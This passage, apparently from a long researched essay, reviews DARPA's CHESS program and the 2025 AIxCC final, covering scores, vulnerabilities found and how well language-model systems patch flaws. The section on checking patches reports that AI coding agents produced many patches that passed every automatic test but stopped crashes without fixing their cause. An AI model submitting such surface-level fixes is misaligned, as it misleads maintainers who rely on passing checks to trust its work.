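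Its figures for CHESS need a small correction. The table of protocols lists 11 accepted CHESS proofs for HTTP programs and 13 in all, but the results for individual programs add up to 10 and 12. By that count, HTTP programs produced 83% of the proofs, still a large majority, but eight of the ten came from Channing. The other HTTP programs produced only two of the remaining four.

Quincy, the web browser with a complexity of 18,070, also used HTTP. Its planted flaw appears when a web page leaves out a closing quotation mark. The browser keeps searching for the mark past the end of the text and reveals whatever is stored next in memory. The control team, which had the source code, found the flaw. No CHESS team submitted anything for Quincy.

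This does not show that complexity stopped the CHESS teams, because they also failed on most of the small programs, including Tillary, the simplest at 509. It also does not show that experts can cope with complexity in general, since someone who starts with the code for reading quotation marks can find Quincy's flaw without understanding the rest of the browser.

### Problems with the comparison

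The CHESS teams barely tried some of the programs, logging less than an hour each on Girard, which handles a vector image format, and Ovington, a database. In both, Cromulence had hidden the flaws in features that are never reached in normal use. It expected testers to run the poller, see which parts of the code had not run, and look there.

More time might not have been enough, since the control team spent thirty hours on Girard, with source code, and proved nothing. On average, solved programs had received twice as many hours of analysis as unsolved ones. The extra work may have produced the solutions, but people may also have spent more time on programs where they were already making progress.

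Cromulence's report gives no times for individual proofs, so it does not show whether the CHESS teams were as fast as the control team. The teams logged hours for experts, novices and non-hackers, but the report does not break the hours down by group. The evaluation therefore does not show whether less skilled people contributed to the twelve accepted proofs, which was one of the main questions CHESS set out to answer.

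After writing the challenges, Cromulence learned that some components of the CHESS system did not support some of the input and output methods the programs used. A tool that does not recognize the function through which data enters a program cannot follow that data to a flaw.

It is unclear from the scores how much the mismatch mattered, because Cromulence does not say which methods lacked support. Five programs used the simplest method, plain read and write calls. Eight of the twelve accepted CHESS proofs were for programs in this group, but all eight were for Channing. The CHESS teams solved none of the other four programs that used this method, but solved four of the ten that did not. If the simplest method was the best supported, that support was not enough for the teams to solve most of the programs that used it.

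Access to source code was also uneven. Three of the CHESS teams had it for every program, while the control team had it for only eight. The control team still solved five of the remaining seven programs, and the CHESS teams solved three.

The biggest gap in the design is that the CHESS evaluation did not test the machines alone. Without that comparison, which the HaCRS experiment had included, it could not measure what people added. It also had no group of similar people working without the CHESS system. The scores would look the same whether a CHESS team member found Channing's login flaws simply by reading the code or the system found them with almost no help.

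The evaluation is fairly strong evidence that the first CHESS prototype was well behind a team of professionals with ordinary tools. Six teams solved fewer than half as many programs as one team did, and none of the known problems clearly accounts for a difference that large. The evaluation is much weaker evidence about whether combining people and machines is a good idea, because the prototype was new and the test did not isolate the effect of the combination.

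### The missing later scores

For Phase 2, Cromulence planned to add JavaScript programs that run on Node.js, more classes of weakness, and open-source code, including whole applications with flaws added. It expected teams to find more flaws that nobody had planted, and welcomed this because finding such flaws was the purpose of CHESS.

No scores from Phase 2 or Phase 3 appear to be public. DARPA's program page gives no results, and the introduction to Cromulence's public collection of test programs, *CHESS Challenges*, refers readers only to the Phase 1 report. William Scherlis, the director of the DARPA office responsible for CHESS, presented the program's accomplishments in October 2021. His slides, *Supply Chain Dilemmas*, list flaws found in real software but include no comparison with the control team.

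Secrecy only partly explains the lack of published later scores. DARPA's guide for contractors exempted planted vulnerabilities from its restrictions, so the rules alone would not have prevented DARPA from publishing those scores. But the restrictions could have covered some of the unplanted flaws in the Phase 2 programs, if they came from real open-source code.

The test programs are easier to obtain. Cromulence notes that many packages in its collection are based on existing open-source software, which the Phase 1 rules did not allow, so the collection probably includes challenges from later phases. Other researchers can try their own tools on the programs, but there are no published control team results from the later phases to compare with.

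## Flaws found in real software, and the return to full autonomy

In October 2021, about a year after the test against the control team, DARPA credited the CHESS prototype with finding 108 vulnerabilities in real software. Scherlis listed five critical ones in Adobe products, affecting more than a billion devices, and 103 in packages for Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript outside a web browser. In his slides, he described the flaws as responsibly disclosed, which normally means telling the maintainers privately so they have time to fix them.

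### The Adobe and Node.js claims

The Adobe claim is hard to check because the slides name no products, advisories or tools, and Adobe's security bulletins normally credit whoever reported a flaw, not the program that funded the work. The figure of a billion devices reflects how widely the products were installed, so a single flaw in a popular product would give the same number.

If the product was Adobe's PDF reader, finding flaws in it would fit the program's schedule, since a PDF parser was the typical software for Phase 2. It would also be a big advance from the small test programs of 2020. But critical flaws in PDF readers often involve memory corruption, which fuzzers could already find, so the discoveries would be little evidence that CHESS could find the classes of vulnerability it was supposed to add.

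According to the slides, the 103 Node.js vulnerabilities affected "over 55% of all downloaded Node JS packages", or 4.5 million a week, but the percentage is probably wrong as written. If both numbers refer to downloads, all Node.js packages together had only about 8 million downloads a week. *Detecting Node.js prototype pollution vulnerabilities via object lookup analysis* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2021) lists 2.5 million weekly downloads for one package, undefsafe, which would be almost a third of that total. The 55% probably refers to a narrower group that the slides do not define.

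The Node.js finds may have come from GAMEPLAY, a $3 million DARPA-funded project that the University of Illinois at Chicago (UIC) announced in February 2019, three months after the planned start of CHESS. JavaScript was one of its target languages. GAMEPLAY was meant to run mostly on its own, with a person giving input when a decision came up. This closely matches CHESS, but UIC did not name CHESS as the program behind the project.

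One of UIC's partners was Johns Hopkins University, where Li and Kang's group built two tools for analyzing Node.js packages, ObjLupAnsys and ODGen. *Mining Node.js Vulnerabilities via Object Dependence Graph and Query* (2022) describes ODGen. Ten vulnerable packages on the ObjLupAnsys list together had 4.7 million weekly downloads, close to DARPA's 4.5 million. The Johns Hopkins group and the leaders of GAMEPLAY later co-wrote *Scaling JavaScript Abstract Interpretation to Detect and Exploit Node.js Taint-style Vulnerability* (2023). These connections are circumstantial and do not establish that CHESS paid for either tool.

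If the 103 vulnerabilities came from these tools, people may have contributed little to finding them. Li and colleagues presented both tools as automatic analysis, with no step where a collaborator supplies missing facts. There is no evidence on whether people helped find the Adobe flaws. The finds show that something built or used under CHESS worked on real software, but they are no better evidence than the 2020 scores that the collaboration worked.

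### How CHESS ended

On its page about the completed program, DARPA does not mention a handover to the military or to a company, though there may have been one that it did not announce. DARPA planned an integrated system, but the program's public results are separate pieces: MATE, CAVA's recording tools and Cromulence's test programs.

DARPA's next big contest in this field, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), ran from 2023 to 2025 and left out the human collaborators. As in the Cyber Grand Challenge, cyber reasoning systems worked entirely by themselves, but they could now use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the contest.

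At least one CHESS participant also competed in the final. Trail of Bits, a partner in MATE, came second with a system called Buttercup. Shellphish, the hacking team that the leaders of CHECRS came from, finished fifth. There is no clear evidence that either team reused software from CHESS.

### The AIxCC final

The most detailed account of the August 2025 final is *SoK*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who had access to the contest's database and the finalists' code. Some of them had worked on the winning system, and others were at Kudu Dynamics, the company that coordinated the disclosure of new flaws.

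Seven systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenges based on real open-source projects in C and Java. The projects included the download tool curl, the PDF library PDFBox and Wireshark, a network analyzer with 4.9 million lines of code. The organizers had planted 63 vulnerabilities in the scored challenges, mostly new ones modeled on old flaws, so that the language models could not rely on memorized answers.

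In some AIxCC challenges, a system had to search a whole project for flaws. In others, it received a recent change to the code and had to find the flaws that the change had introduced. DARPA had banned comparing versions of the code in CHESS, but AIxCC included it because maintainers have to check new code before accepting it.

A proof of vulnerability earned one or two points, depending on how quickly it arrived, and a patch earned three to six. Systems could also earn points for judging security alerts and for matching proofs to the right patches.

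| Team | Proofs | Patches | Accuracy penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | −0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | −0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | −16.3 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | −13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | −0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | −0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | −1.1 | 9.6 |

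The seven systems together correctly patched 43 of the 63 planted flaws, a total added up from the counts in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. They also found 25 unplanted vulnerabilities in ten projects and patched 12 of them. Nine of the 25 were in PDFBox, so machines working alone found new flaws in the kind of program that CHESS had planned to reach with human help in Phase 2.

Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000 in total, or roughly $2,000 per challenge. Five of the seven teams spent less than a quarter of their language model budget.

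The scores depended heavily on which systems kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early, but their systems stopped about halfway through, and Team Atlanta built most of its lead after that. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-most points for proofs but almost none for patches, because the code that submitted patches had a bug. Theori would have come second without its penalty for inaccurate submissions.

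Zhang and colleagues also tried basic tools on the planted flaws in the lab. An ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63. They concluded that a system that reliably applied such basic techniques throughout the contest would have finished in the top three. So the ranking is a poor guide to which team had the best ideas about finding vulnerabilities.

### Meaning and context

The premise of CHESS was that meaning and context were "beyond the grasp of modern automation". The CHECRS team was more careful, and UCSB's *CHECKMATE! SecLab receives $11.7 million grant from DARPA CHESS program* describes the obstacle as world knowledge and logical reasoning that machines "do not possess (yet)".

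The best evidence that this has changed is that the AIxCC systems found 22 of the 29 planted flaws that the fuzzer missed. This result is also the fairest to compare with the 2020 evaluation, which left out flaws that a fuzzer had found. The CHESS teams solved five of the fifteen programs in that evaluation.

The comparison still favors AIxCC. Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in challenges where the system was given the change that introduced the flaw. Every AIxCC system had the source code, while half of the CHESS teams worked from binaries. The organizers also supplied harnesses, small programs that feed input into a particular part of the software, so the systems did not have to work out where an attack could enter.

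Even so, language models did work for which HaCRS had needed Mechanical Turk workers. A model read the code, worked out what input it expected and wrote a short Python script to produce it. The input could be a spreadsheet or a PDF containing a form, which nobody could have typed at a prompt. To reach some flaws, the input had to pass a check after the program had decompressed it or converted its characters, and the models could reason backwards through those steps.

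Some systems also used language models to search for flaws directly. The model picked out suspicious code, and then it or another model tried to write an input that would trigger the flaw. If the input failed, the system could pass it to the fuzzer, which might modify it until it triggered the flaw.

The language models' contribution is difficult to separate from that of the other parts of these systems. But the team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain used only language models and ordinary parallel fuzzing, and it found several flaws that the fuzzer alone had missed. The Java results also suggest that the language models helped. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java, where the input often had to follow complicated rules. Theori, whose system relied most on language models acting independently, scored highest for proofs in Java.

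Seven flaws were missed by both the fuzzer and all seven systems. Two were in curl and required input that had gone through encryption or similar calculations, and the models kept getting those calculations wrong. In PDFBox, one easily triggered flaw made the program hang repeatedly, so the search could not reach the deeper ones. The Stagefright analyst had fixed each flaw before fuzzing again, but no AIxCC system tried this.

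These models date from mid-2025, and newer ones, which are much stronger, probably avoid some of these failures. Researchers have also studied other kinds of software. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) uses language models to find and confirm flaws that let untrusted input reach a sensitive operation, such as a system command. *ChainAgent* (2026) automates the search for flaws in PHP web applications that an attacker can chain together.

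However, AIxCC did not test the payroll problem, where no general rule determines who may download a salary record. A proof had to make the program behave abnormally, for instance by crashing. The planted flaws went beyond memory corruption to include path traversal and command injection, but a tool can detect those with a general rule, such as one against opening files outside a given folder.

A language model could probably infer from common knowledge about offices that a clerk should not see a manager's salary, filling what CHESS called an information gap without human help. But it could not infer that one company has authorized a particular clerk to run the payroll, unless someone had written this down in text available to the model. CHESS's premise that machines need people to fill such gaps was therefore wrong, or at least soon out of date, for gaps that a machine can fill from code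 and general knowledge. It still holds for facts that only the software's users know.

### Checking the patches

Patching was harder to automate than finding flaws, mainly because a bad patch can look like a good one. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI agents a working proof of each planted flaw and asked for a patch. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, and a simple agent designed for security patches. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

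For 53 of the 63 flaws, Claude Code produced patches that passed every automatic check: the program still compiled, the proof no longer worked and the project's own tests succeeded. Two people then reviewed the patches and found a correct one for only 33 of those 53 flaws. The other agent did slightly worse, with 31 of 57.

Many of the bad patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause. A common one limited how many times a loop could run instead of correcting the mistake that made it endless. Others damaged the program. A patch to an image library produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures, and the tests did not check for this. In Wireshark, some patches used the length stated in a packet instead of the length the program had verified. Someone who knew the code could have explained in a sentence which length to use, so this is the kind of information gap that CHESS described.

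The two agents used about $341 of language model time for the whole experiment, while reviewing their patches by hand took two person-weeks. If this is at all typical, making patches cheaper to generate will not help maintainers much until reviewing them takes less time.

The contest systems varied more. About 84% of Team Atlanta's patches and 79% of Trail of Bits' were correct, but only 32% of Theori's and 23% of those from All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain. Shellphish had no incorrect patches. It filtered them strictly, including by fuzzing each patched program for five minutes, but scored far fewer points for patches than the leaders. Zhang and colleagues thought its record partly reflected which flaws it had patched.

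The systems had mixed results with security alerts, which maintainers also have to sort through. The organizers sent out 13 alerts, of which eight were real. The two teams that used a language model to assess every alert got ten and nine right, compared with the eight that a system would have got right by accepting them all. Teams that relied on proofs were usually right when they accepted an alert, but they could not reject a false one, because failing to find a proof does not show that there is no flaw.

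AIxCC awarded points for a proof based on when it arrived, regardless of how much harm the flaw could do, so it did not test whether machines can decide which flaws to fix first. Kudu Dynamics worked with OSTIF and ADA Logics to coordinate disclosure of the 25 new vulnerabilities to the affected projects.
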